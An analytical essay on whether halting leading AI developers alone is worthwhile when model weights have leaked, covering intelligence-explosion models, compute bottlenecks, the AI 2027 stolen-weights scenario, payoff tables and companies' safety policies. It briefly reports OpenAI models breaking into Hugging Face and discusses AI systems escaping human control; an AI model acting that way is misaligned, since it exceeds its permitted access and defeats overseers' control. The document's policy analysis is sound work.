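There is some evidence that followers could continue alone. DeepSeek invented methods that save memory and simplify reinforcement learning, and other companies have adopted them. Epoch AI also found that Z.ai and MiniMax use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which it takes as a sign that copying doesn't remove the need for research compute. This finding also means that both companies already have researchers who know how to run experiments, and would still have them if American developers stopped.

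### AI research done by AI

At a steady pace, outsiders would overtake a halted frontier by months or a few years. A fast takeoff requires the pace to rise. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster, without needing new chips. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, while new chips and data centres take years.

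They estimate that once AI reaches the level of an expert researcher at today's running costs, a single frontier developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. A developer outside the halt with 1 percent of that compute would have at least tens of thousands, more than any AI company employs. If progress depended only on the number of researchers, even a fairly small developer outside the halt could start an intelligence explosion.

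The loop can still stall. Each improvement may be harder to find than the one before, experiments need chips, some tasks may be hard to automate, and training runs take months however capable their designers are. Chan and colleagues summarise the first problem with a number they call the returns to research effort. If it is above 1, the growing AI workforce more than makes up for the increasing difficulty, and progress accelerates. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. If returns stayed that high after full automation, and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

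These estimates depend heavily on the condition that nothing else gets in the way. Most of the dispute is about whether a shortage of compute for experiments would, and that shortage would be much worse for developers outside the halt than for the companies the estimates describe.

### Whether compute sets a ceiling

Economists use a standard formula for how far one input can replace another:

R = [a·K^p + (1 − a)·L^p]^(1/p)

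Here R is the effective amount of research, K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour (human or AI), and *a*, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to compute. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − p), measures how easily labour can stand in for compute. If it is high, a large team can make up for a lack of chips by choosing experiments more carefully, but if it is low, the team has to wait for results.

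When the elasticity is below one, p is negative. As L grows without limit, L^p shrinks towards zero and its term disappears from the formula, leaving

R = a^(1/p)·K.

Adding AI labour cannot raise research above this ceiling, which is proportional to compute (K). A holder with 1 percent of the compute therefore has a ceiling 1 percent as high.

The table below gives values for *a* = 0.5. A frontier developer with human researchers starts with K, L and R all equal to 1, and AI then multiplies its labour. The last column gives the ceiling for an outsider with unlimited labour and 1 percent of the developer's compute.

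| Elasticity | R with 10× labour | R with 100× labour | Ceiling | Ceiling with 1% of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 | 0.16 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | none | none |

At an elasticity of 0.8, only a little below one, the frontier developer could speed up its research sixteenfold, while the outsider could never do even a sixth of the research the developer did before it had AI help. A compute bottleneck could therefore be mild enough to allow an explosive speed-up at a large company but still prevent one for a small holder of the weights.

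When the elasticity is above one, p is positive and L^p grows along with L, so the ceiling on research disappears. An outsider with enough AI researchers could match any amount of research, however few experiments it could run. But AI researchers also need chips, so an outsider with 1 percent of the developer's compute can run only 1 percent as many copies of the same model. In this formula, dividing both K and L by 100 also divides R by 100, so the outsider starts with 1 percent of the developer's research at any elasticity.

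#### What a shortage of chips does to the timetable

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, connect research to progress with a second equation:

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·R^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, and dA/dt is how quickly it improves. The constant θ sets the overall scale. If φ is below 1, each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Better algorithms also let the same chips run more AI researchers, so the number of researchers, L, rises with A, creating a feedback loop.

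If labour can easily replace compute, growth is explosive whenever φ + λ is above 1, which Whitfill and Wu think is possible. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below 1, growth is explosive only if φ alone is above 1. Ideas would then be getting easier to find so quickly that human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

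The two equations imply that an outsider with the same model and methods, but a fraction *x* of the compute, goes through the same stages as the frontier developer would have, but takes (1/*x*)^λ times as long. This ignores human researchers and any chips the outsider adds later. With a tenth of the compute, the outsider takes ten times as long if λ = 1 and about three times as long if λ = 0.5.

Applied to the year and a half in which Chan and colleagues' developer speeds up tenfold, this gives the following times.

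| Outsider's share of the developer's compute | Time if λ = 0.5 | Time if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 10% | 4.7 years | 15 years |
| 1% | 15 years | 150 years |

These numbers are crude. Z.ai's record suggests that the model may overestimate how much a shortage of compute slows a developer, unless copying explains most of that record. Still, a developer with 1 percent of the compute seems unlikely to reach a takeoff within months, even on assumptions that favour an intelligence explosion. A state with a tenth of the compute could plausibly reach one during a long halt, though probably not within a year or two.

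#### Two estimates that point in opposite directions

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure the elasticity, using figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can replace researchers with chips should respond by buying many more chips per researcher, so how strongly it responds reveals the elasticity.

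They first counted compute the usual way, as a number of operations, and estimated an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58. At that value, labour and compute would replace each other easily, and a software explosion would be possible.

Then they counted compute by the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. A trillion-weight model may have quirks that don't show up in a small one, so researchers may need bigger experiments as models grow. By this measure, the cost of an experiment had risen faster than the cost of a researcher. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

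Neither estimate is strong enough to settle the dispute. They come from only 27 company-years of data, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess some important inputs. For example, according to one news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. As they point out, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, which could make the estimate near zero badly wrong. The data also stop before AI did much research.

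The dispute therefore depends on how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments in some cases, and that more research might make this easier. They call the evidence mixed and want more data from the companies.

An outsider with few chips could still run many experiments on smaller models at their full size, and might discover excellent methods for training them. But to surpass a stolen frontier model, it would need to know which of those methods still worked at the frontier model's size.

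#### How long one turn of the loop takes

Even without a compute ceiling, the loop can run only as fast as developers can build each new system. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time this takes the generation time. In many earlier models of an intelligence explosion, ability rises without limit before some finite date. Ord shows that this can't happen if the generation time stays fixed, however much each generation improves on the last. The generation time must fall rapidly towards zero.

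Ability can still grow faster than exponentially while staying finite at every date. In one of Ord's examples, the logarithm of ability grows exponentially, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Someone living through this might not notice much difference from an explosion. A fixed generation time therefore limits how many improvements outsiders can make during a halt, but it doesn't rule out danger from them.

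A small holder with 1,000 chips could train at most two generations of models a year, because a K3-sized training run takes about five months on that many chips. Progress could be faster if repeatedly post-training one model turns out to be enough, without a new training run for each generation.

Ord also points out that self-improvement widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. When all developers are working at full speed, this puts the followers at a disadvantage. If the leaders halt while an outsider continues, the outsider becomes the leader and the halted developers fall further behind each month.

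### What AI has added to research so far

The takeoff models depend on how much AI speeds up research, and the companies that have figures for this disagree. Anthropic estimated that AI led 26 percent of its research and development work in August, based on ratings by its own AI models. But a share of the work is different from a gain in speed. If AI takes over the easiest quarter of a job and people spend as long as before on the rest, the job gets at most a third faster.

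Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up the company's progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, and it credited an unusually good result for one model to more compute and organisational investment. At the end of November, The News International reported an interview in which Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains.

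The two statements from Google are hard to reconcile unless a lot changed in six weeks or they refer to different things. AI could be a major factor in each new model without speeding up the overall pace if its help is so far only offsetting diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues similarly judge that productivity gains are still below the level that would trigger an explosion but are probably approaching it.

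The most relevant result for outsiders with few chips comes from Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well a model chooses experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, each model designed the experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while the same coding agent always ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

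This is direct evidence that AI labour can partly replace compute. At 2.3 times the efficiency, someone holding the weights with 1 percent of the frontier's compute could learn as much from experiments as human experts could with 2.3 percent. If efficiency kept doubling every three months for another year, that 2.3 percent would rise to 37 percent, and the shortage of chips would no longer seem to offer much protection.

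There are two reasons to doubt that outsiders would get that far. First, the tasks are small compared with improving a frontier model, so they don't show whether the savings carry over to large experiments. Second, the doublings came from new models that the leading companies built. Once those companies stop, outsiders have to produce the next doubling themselves, with the chips they have.

Open-weight models are also worse at this kind of work. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own research, such as writing short reports and analysing data. The best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks and poorly on open-ended ones, such as designing informative experiments. Open-weight models struggled even with the clearly defined tasks. Outsiders would therefore start with a weaker research assistant than the halted developers have, unless they had stolen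 a frontier model.

### The stolen weights in *AI 2027*

The best-known account of a takeoff involving stolen weights is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in 2025. In it, the leading American company, OpenBrain, builds Agent-2, a model that is very good at AI research, and keeps it for internal use. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights and give them to DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, which is about six months behind. No developer in the scenario has halted, and several of its assumptions would change under a halt, but it is detailed enough to show what a thief would need.

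#### The theft

OpenBrain's security is at RAND's SL3, about the same as real companies' security now or slightly better, so the assumption that a state could break in is reasonable. The spies use an employee's login to reach about 25 servers and copy about 4 percent of the file from each. The active operation takes less than two hours. An AI monitor detects the unusual traffic, but too late.

Chinese leaders have already chosen not to steal the previous model, Agent-1, because they expected only one theft to succeed. Under a halt they would have less reason to hesitate, since no better model would be coming, but OpenBrain would have more time to improve its defences. Dean (2025) rates the security of weights and algorithmic secrets separately in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, and the scenario assumes that Chinese spies have been collecting the secrets for years. DeepCent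 therefore gets the weights along with much of the knowledge it needs to use them.

#### The thief's chips

In the scenario, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute. By the time of the theft, its government has gathered 40 percent of that, or nearly 5 percent of the world's total, in one protected zone. The 12 percent figure is close to the real one. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 10 percent of the compute added worldwide since 2022 went to China and 72 percent to the United States.

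A 2026 reader may doubt that degree of concentration more than the total. China's real AI companies compete with one another and buy their own chips. With only an ordinary company's share, DeepCent would run fewer copies of Agent-2 and far fewer experiments. But after stealing the world's best research model, the Chinese government would have a strong reason to pool those chips, and it could probably do so.

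#### The speed-up

Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that Agent-2 triples OpenBrain's rate of algorithmic progress. Today's evidence supports this assumption least, since Google DeepMind was reporting no significant speed-up as recently as October. Even if algorithmic progress did triple, overall progress would only double, because in the scenario better algorithms account for about half of AI progress and more compute for the other half.

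DeepCent might not get the same benefit from the same model. Suppose that without AI help it would improve algorithms at 0.3 of OpenBrain's unaided pace, and that a halt cuts off its supply of new chips. Even if Agent-2 tripled that rate to 0.9, DeepCent's overall progress would be 0.45 of OpenBrain's unaided pace. After two years, it would be about eleven months of unaided OpenBrain progress beyond the stolen model. That could produce a dangerous model, but the pace is far too slow for a takeoff within months unless each new model speeds up research much more than the last.

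AI 2027 includes such acceleration, but bottlenecks and diminishing returns limit it. In March 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times human speed. Algorithmic progress is still only four times as fast as it would be without AI. So even people who expect a very fast takeoff assume that adding labour alone speeds up research only to a limited extent. Having fewer copies would slow a thief less than proportionally, but the thief would run short of experiments sooner.

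#### The competitor that keeps going

The scenario's most important assumption for judging a halt is that OpenBrain keeps developing AI after its model is stolen. OpenBrain has Agent-3 within about a month of the theft, so DeepCent is behind again before it has made much use of Agent-2. The American government also tries to sabotage DeepCent with cyberattacks, but these do little damage because China has cut the protected zone off from outside networks.

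If OpenBrain had halted, DeepCent would have stayed at the frontier, but it would have stopped getting new secrets from OpenBrain's research and would have had to develop the successors to Agent-2 on its own. We can't infer from the scenario how quickly it would have done that, because in it DeepCent always has a leading company to follow.

The story also gives no independent evidence that stolen weights would let a follower catch up with the leader. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, DeepCent again steals Agent-2 while more than six months behind, but that scenario builds on the same fictional world. Kokotajlo and colleagues said that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their median forecasts were later. They also thought that events during 2027 could plausibly run about five times slower or faster than in the story.

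Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 and fails. Its spies do get algorithmic secrets from American companies, but these are of little use because Russia has no serious AI project.

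## What halting only the compliant developers gains and costs

If capable weights have already leaked or spread and only the compliant developers stop, outsiders will have a dangerous model, but they would have it even if nobody stopped. The fair comparison is therefore between this halt and a world where the leading companies continue while outsiders hold the same weights.

### Fewer new models to copy or steal

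Halting the leading companies ends their supply of new models that outsiders can imitate, distill or steal, so it slows the outsiders too. If outsiders then advanced at half the old pace, a follower who started three months behind would be nine months past today's frontier after two years. Without the halt, a follower who stayed three months behind the leaders would be 21 months past it. A thief who starts with today's best model would be 12 months past the frontier after two years of the halt, compared with 24 months if the leaders carried on and the thief stole their newest model at the end.

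The halt therefore leaves outsiders with weaker models than they would otherwise have had, but it also puts them ahead of the halted companies, which never happens while the leaders keep developing. The weaker models matter more for dangers that depend mainly on how capable a model is, such as helping someone make a virus or escaping human control. In a contest between hackers and defenders, or between two armies, the gap between the sides matters more, so the outsiders' lead is the greater concern.

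All of this depends on outsiders slowing down once they have nobody to follow. If they kept up their old pace alone, they would be 21 months past today's frontier whether or not the compliant developers halted.

The next leak could also be worse than the last. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, recommends security of roughly RAND's SL4 for any developer whose models can automate AI research. Outside reviewers put Anthropic and OpenAI at least one level below that. If the two companies carry on, they may build such a model before they can protect it to the recommended standard. Anthropic promises only to complete ambitious research projects on security, not to meet the recommendation.

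Existing models, such as Anthropic's unreleased Model 2, would still need better protection during a halt. But the longer the halt lasted, the less advantage a stolen model would offer over those that developers outside the halt had built themselves.

### Handing the lead to less careful developers

In the same policy, Anthropic makes the main argument against stopping alone. It writes that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen when it wrote the policy.

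David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on technology, uses Kimi K3 to make a broader case against regulation. The day after Moonshot launched the model in July, he noted that it had topped a ranking of web programming ability and complained that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centres and a push for government approval of new models. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* contrasts his position with Anthropic's proposal, five weeks earlier, to let the government block models that fail independent safety tests. Sacks would deal with risks "in a targeted way" and otherwise leave developers alone.

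K3 is good evidence that Moonshot is close behind, but not that regulation helped it get there. The American government had been restricting new models for only a couple of months, probably too short a time to have affected K3 much. British and American testers found K3 well behind the leading models at hacking, although it did well at web programming. Still, Sacks is right that the smaller a country's lead, the sooner it would lose it in a halt, even if no regulation has slowed anybody yet.

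Better support for his conclusion comes from Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*. Chan thinks the gap between K3 and the American models is too narrow for distillation alone to explain, and also credits Chinese companies' talent and resources. If he is right, Chinese companies would slow down less than American companies hope once they had nothing left to distill.

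The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made the national version of the argument in September, when he said that America can't pause because China won't, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". He treats falling behind as the worst outcome. The people who most want a halt disagree, because they think an American company might build a system that nobody can control.

### The danger from the leaders' own models

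The companies with the most chips and the best models are the most likely to build such a system first. A partial halt that prevents this is useful even after weights have spread, provided that outsiders don't build one soon afterwards.

Some of the strongest warnings come from inside these companies. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* also quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and says his company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger was supporting Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned because he thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

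These statements weaken the claim that the lead is safest with the present leaders. That claim holds only if the leaders are more careful than their rivals and their extra care is enough to make a difference. OpenAI acknowledged in August that before it tightened its rules, it had not monitored every training run in which a model could use tools. Moonshot published K3 in a form that helped testers with hacking without refusing. OpenAI and Anthropic are probably more careful than Moonshot, but judging by Hubinger's estimate, they may still not be careful enough.

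Many of the employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement conclude that everyone must slow down together. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that no actor is willing to stop alone, so survival depends on coordination. His colleague Jason Wolfe wrote that competition rewards whoever will move fastest and accept the most risk. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, fears an international race that no nation wins. By a rough count that thezvi reprints, about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's, but a disproportionate number of the signers were senior.

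The claim that nobody can stop alone is convenient for a company that does not want to stop. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, points out that technology companies have often said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite, and he accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat bills that would require outside audits. Gao says that nobody is willing to stop alone, not that nobody is able to, which is more careful than the usual summary of the staff's position.

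### The prisoner's dilemma with and without misaligned AI

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but if both refuse, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

In the table below, a leading company and an outsider each choose whether to halt. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the outsider's. Each does best by continuing alone, worth 4 points, and worst by halting alone, worth 1.

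| | Outsider halts | Outsider continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader halts** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Leader continues** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the outsider halts, the leader gets 4 by continuing and 3 by halting. If the outsider continues, the leader gets 2 by continuing and 1 by halting. The leader therefore continues in both cases, and so does the outsider, for the same reasons. Each gets 2, although each would have gotten 3 if both had halted.

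The table leaves out the possibility that the winner builds something nobody can control. Suppose that such a system would cost each player 20 points, whoever built it, and that the chance of it is 10 percent if one player continues and 12 percent if both do. The expected loss is then 2 points when one continues and 2.4 when both continue. Subtracting it from the first table gives this:

| | Outsider halts | Outsider continues |
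|---|---|---|
| **Leader halts** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **Leader continues** | 2, −1 | −0.4, −0.4 |

Now the leader would rather halt if the outsider does, because winning the race is no longer worth the risk. But if the outsider continues, the leader still does better by continuing. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each player is willing to halt and needs only a good reason to believe the other will too. That makes inspections far more useful than in the first game, where a player who was certain the other would halt would take advantage by continuing.

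Whether the leader should halt alone depends on how much its own work adds to the danger. Call the chance of catastrophe *p*₂ if both continue and *p*₁ if only the outsider does. The catastrophe costs *D*, and the leader loses *C* by letting the outsider get ahead. Halting alone is then better for the leader if

(*p*₂ − *p*₁)·*D* > *C*.

In the example, *C* is 1 point and the left side is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, so the leader continues. If the danger with both continuing were 20 percent instead of 12, the left side would be 2 and the leader should stop, whatever the outsider did.

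The main positions in the debate differ over these quantities. Bessent's remark implies that *C* is enormous. Hubinger and Gao think *D* is the death of everyone, and if that is worth 1,000 points, halting alone is better even if it lowers the danger by only slightly more than a tenth of a percentage point. Anthropic argues against stopping alone because the outsider would build the dangerous system with weaker protections, so *p*₁ may be *higher* than *p*₂. If so, no value of *D* would justify a lone halt.

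Leaked weights weaken the case for halting alone in this formula. They make the outsider more dangerous by itself, which raises *p*₁, and bring it closer to taking the lead, which raises *C*. The size of both effects depends on the outsider's chips. An outsider with a hundredth of a leading company's compute seems unlikely to reach a takeoff within months, so *p*₁ should stay well below *p*₂ during a short halt. A state with a tenth of the compute could be a much bigger problem during a long halt.

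The model is too simple in several ways. An outsider that doesn't believe in the danger would still be playing the first game, so it would continue no matter what the leader did. There are many outsiders, and the leader can't negotiate with the ones it doesn't know about. Even among known companies, an agreement between competitors to slow down could break antitrust law, as the OpenAI employee Geoff Penington noted when he signed the statement.

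The model also treats halting as a single, permanent choice, but a company can stop for a month and then reconsider. An outsider three months behind, working at half the leaders' old pace, would need six months to catch up. A leader could therefore halt alone for less than six months and still be ahead when it resumed.

### What the companies' safety policies allow

The largest American developers have written down what they would do if a rival goes ahead without safeguards. Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy, in 2023, to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise in February 2026. One executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions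 to avoid slowing development*.

The current version, in force since July, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix describes two situations in which Anthropic would delay development. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all of the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

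In the first scenario, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. It would then delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that it had contained catastrophic risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same case. It would then delay until its own protections were at least as good as theirs.

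Neither of the two commitments would apply if a serious leak gave a highly capable model to an outsider with no safety measures, because Anthropic would then have neither a clear lead nor careful competitors. It's unclear whether a state running stolen weights would count as a competitor who has "developed" a model, but Anthropic would have little reason to read the clause as requiring it to stop. The company says it might still pause voluntarily.

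The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers the case where a rival develops or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

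OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's in one respect, because a rival must have acted before OpenAI can relax anything. But "more protective than the rival" is a low standard if the rival has published its weights with almost no protection. The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it looks, because once a dangerous model is free to download, OpenAI could argue that almost any release of its own adds little risk. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, and it told Axios that most of the framework dates from 2023. At the end of September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working out how to put its new training practices into a formal framework.

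Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* takes a similar view of safeguards in general, saying that adopting some of its measures would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This explains why a company might relax its safeguards when others have none, but the statement doesn't itself permit Google DeepMind to do so.

In terms of the payoff tables, Anthropic has said that it will cooperate if others do. That is a reasonable policy in an assurance game, provided someone can supply the evidence Anthropic asks for. But if every developer waits for such evidence before stopping, none will stop first.

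### A real case of stopping alone

OpenAI stopped some of its work on its own in the summer of 2026. After its models broke into Hugging Face, the company first cut off many of the research systems that let models run code or reach the internet. It then found signs that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models. On August 18, the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while OpenAI used smaller training runs to test its safeguards.

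The case shows how a halted company might use its chips. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its new, more secure systems first, and left a significant number of other Astra workloads paused until they met the new standard. It also began monitoring far more of its models' activity, which took compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored. A halt on training would free plenty of compute for this work, which a company in a race has to take from research or customers. It would also free hundreds of researchers who could turn to safety.

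Extra time may also be more useful than it used to be. thezvi quotes a commenter who once thought slowing down was pointless, but was shocked by how much AI agents speed up the best alignment researchers he knows. He now thinks an extra six months "might decide how this goes". This is one person's impression, and agents also speed up capabilities research, but a company under a halt could use them only for alignment research.

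The losses to a developer that halts are harder to judge. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no figure. It nevertheless released Astra in early September, less than three weeks after announcing the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI would have lost more researchers if it had not paused. Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had already left. Stopping alone, at least for a few weeks, doesn't seem to have been the competitive disaster that people in the industry often describe.

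Other developers did not immediately follow OpenAI's pause. Four days before the announcement, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and it kept that position. Moonshot launched a stronger model in October. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, still called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. To her, pacing means that companies give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to.

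Since the pause, OpenAI has asked for rules that would bind its competitors too. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) set out the company's call for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. On November 30, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It wants developers to show that their safeguards work before they pass each agreed limit, but has not yet specified the first limit, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A company can make such a proposal more credibly if it has already paused. But the "Pacing the Frontier" statement came before the announcement, and the Hugging Face break-in caused widespread alarm, so it is hard to give the pause much of the credit.

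### Better models for defenders

A halt would also affect people who use AI to find and fix weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can use the best models before similar abilities become widely available to attackers. Anthropic tried to create such a period with Project Glasswing. In April, it gave Mythos Preview to a small group of companies that maintain important software instead of releasing the model to everyone.

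If the leading companies stopped while outsiders continued, defenders would be left with the last model from before the halt, and attackers' models would gradually catch up with it and then pass it. For defence, this is probably the best argument against a partial halt, because the gap between the two sides' models matters more than how capable either model is.

However, it doesn't apply straight away, because a halt on training leaves existing models running. K3 was still well behind the leading American models at hacking when its weights came out, so defenders with the better models would have had months to use them. A government could also have the halted companies use their spare chips to search for flaws in power grids, hospitals and common software, which would help many organisations more than access to a slightly better model next year. Some defences don't need frontier models. Lehane,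 for example, endorses a Californian bill that would require synthetic DNA companies to screen their orders.

#### Restricted release when open models follow quickly

Restricting a model to trusted users works only as long as nobody else has a similar one. In *Moonshot's Red Queen*, published in July, mtslive argued that K3 had made this period too short to be of much use. K3 appeared three months and ten days after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. mtslive had thought two months of restricted access sensible when open models were at least six months behind closed ones. After K3, mtslive thought developers should assume that any new ability might be public within two months. Keeping it from defenders could then be the larger risk, since attackers would soon have it anyway. A programme like Glasswing might serve 100 companies, but thousands more would go without the tools they needed.

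K3 turned out to be a poor example. Even its successor, K3.1 Pro, seems to have roughly matched Mythos Preview's general ability only in early November. By that measure, restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders nearly seven months, more than enough for the two-month programme the writer had considered reasonable.

The argument gets stronger as the gap narrows, and it also counts in favour of a halt. If a new ability will soon be public once a leading company has developed it, a company that declines to develop it delays when attackers get it. Restricting a finished model can't do that if rivals can steal it or learn from its outputs. On this count, a halt would be a mistake only if outsiders would have developed the same ability just as quickly by themselves.

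#### The letter defending open weights

On July 24, three days before Moonshot published K3's weights, a group of companies published the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Willison recounts that Microsoft organised it and 235 companies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI. He reads it as an attempt to prevent the government from restricting open-weight models.

The signatories argue that closed models aren't inherently safe, since "they can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Relying on a few of them means a single failure could affect everyone. When weights are open, many researchers can look for weaknesses and build safeguards. The signatories also defend distillation as a common and legitimate technique.

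The letter is about publishing models, and a halt is about building them, so a person could support both. Open weights even reduce one disadvantage of a partial halt, because defenders can download the same new models as attackers. But when researchers find a vulnerability in published weights, it remains in every copy already downloaded. If closed models can be breached, as the signatories say, that is also a reason to build fewer dangerous ones. Many of the signatories also have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Amazon and Microsoft rent those chips out.

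Anthropic did not sign the open-weights letter. It replied three days later that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Amodei warned that people could misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. OpenAI supported both the letter and the pacing statement. Lehane reconciles the two by arguing that safety rules should apply to the few companies with the most capable systems, and that most open models compete on cost and control rather than ability. That argument will be harder to maintain if open models increasingly approach today's frontier, as he also expects.

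### A jump when the halt ends

Another possible drawback would come when the halt ends. If companies keep buying chips and researchers keep finding better methods while nobody is allowed to train a large model, the first model trained afterwards could be a much bigger advance than usual.

The size of that step depends on what the halt covers. Anthropic's policy illustrates how it measures progress with a year in which developers use three times as much compute and their methods become three times as efficient, making training effectively nine times larger. The table applies those rates to a two-year halt.

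| What continues during the halt | Possible increase in the first training run |
|---|---|
| More chips and better methods, both at the old pace | 81-fold |
| More chips at the old pace, better methods at half of it | 27-fold |
| No more chips, better methods at half the old pace | 3-fold |

An 81-fold increase would only bring the company to where it would have been without a halt, but it would have skipped the models in between. Developers often discover from such models that something is going wrong, as OpenAI did with the models that broke into Hugging Face. A halt that covers only training could therefore make the next model more dangerous than it would have been, unless safety research had made up for the lost experience.

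Governments could prevent most of the jump by also limiting chips and research, as the MIRI draft does, or by making companies resume in stages. OpenAI took the staged approach on a small scale in August, when it did smaller training runs before its largest one. A company that had stopped alone and fallen a year behind would find this difficult, since every extra stage would keep it behind for longer, so the danger of a jump is greater after a partial halt than after one that everybody obeyed. A partial halt does have the small advantage that outsiders would meanwhile have built some of the skipped models. If they published them, the halted companies could study how those models behaved before training anything larger.

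### The effect of a failed halt on the next one

A halt that visibly fails might make it harder to win support for another. If a foreign company overtook the American ones during a halt, people like Sacks would have a much better example than K3. The economic stakes would make the failure more memorable. About 40 percent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, Axios reports, and a third of the country's wealth is in those shares. Voters who had lost part of their savings in a halt that achieved nothing would be unlikely to accept a second one, even if the danger had grown.

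Nobody has tried a halt long enough to test this. The closest case is Anthropic, which abandoned its pledge to pause while its competitors were still racing. That suggests a commitment can be dropped before anyone has relied on it, and other companies can now cite it as proof that such pledges don't last. OpenAI's pause in August, by contrast, ended without discrediting anything, probably because it was short and had a limited purpose that the company could achieve alone.

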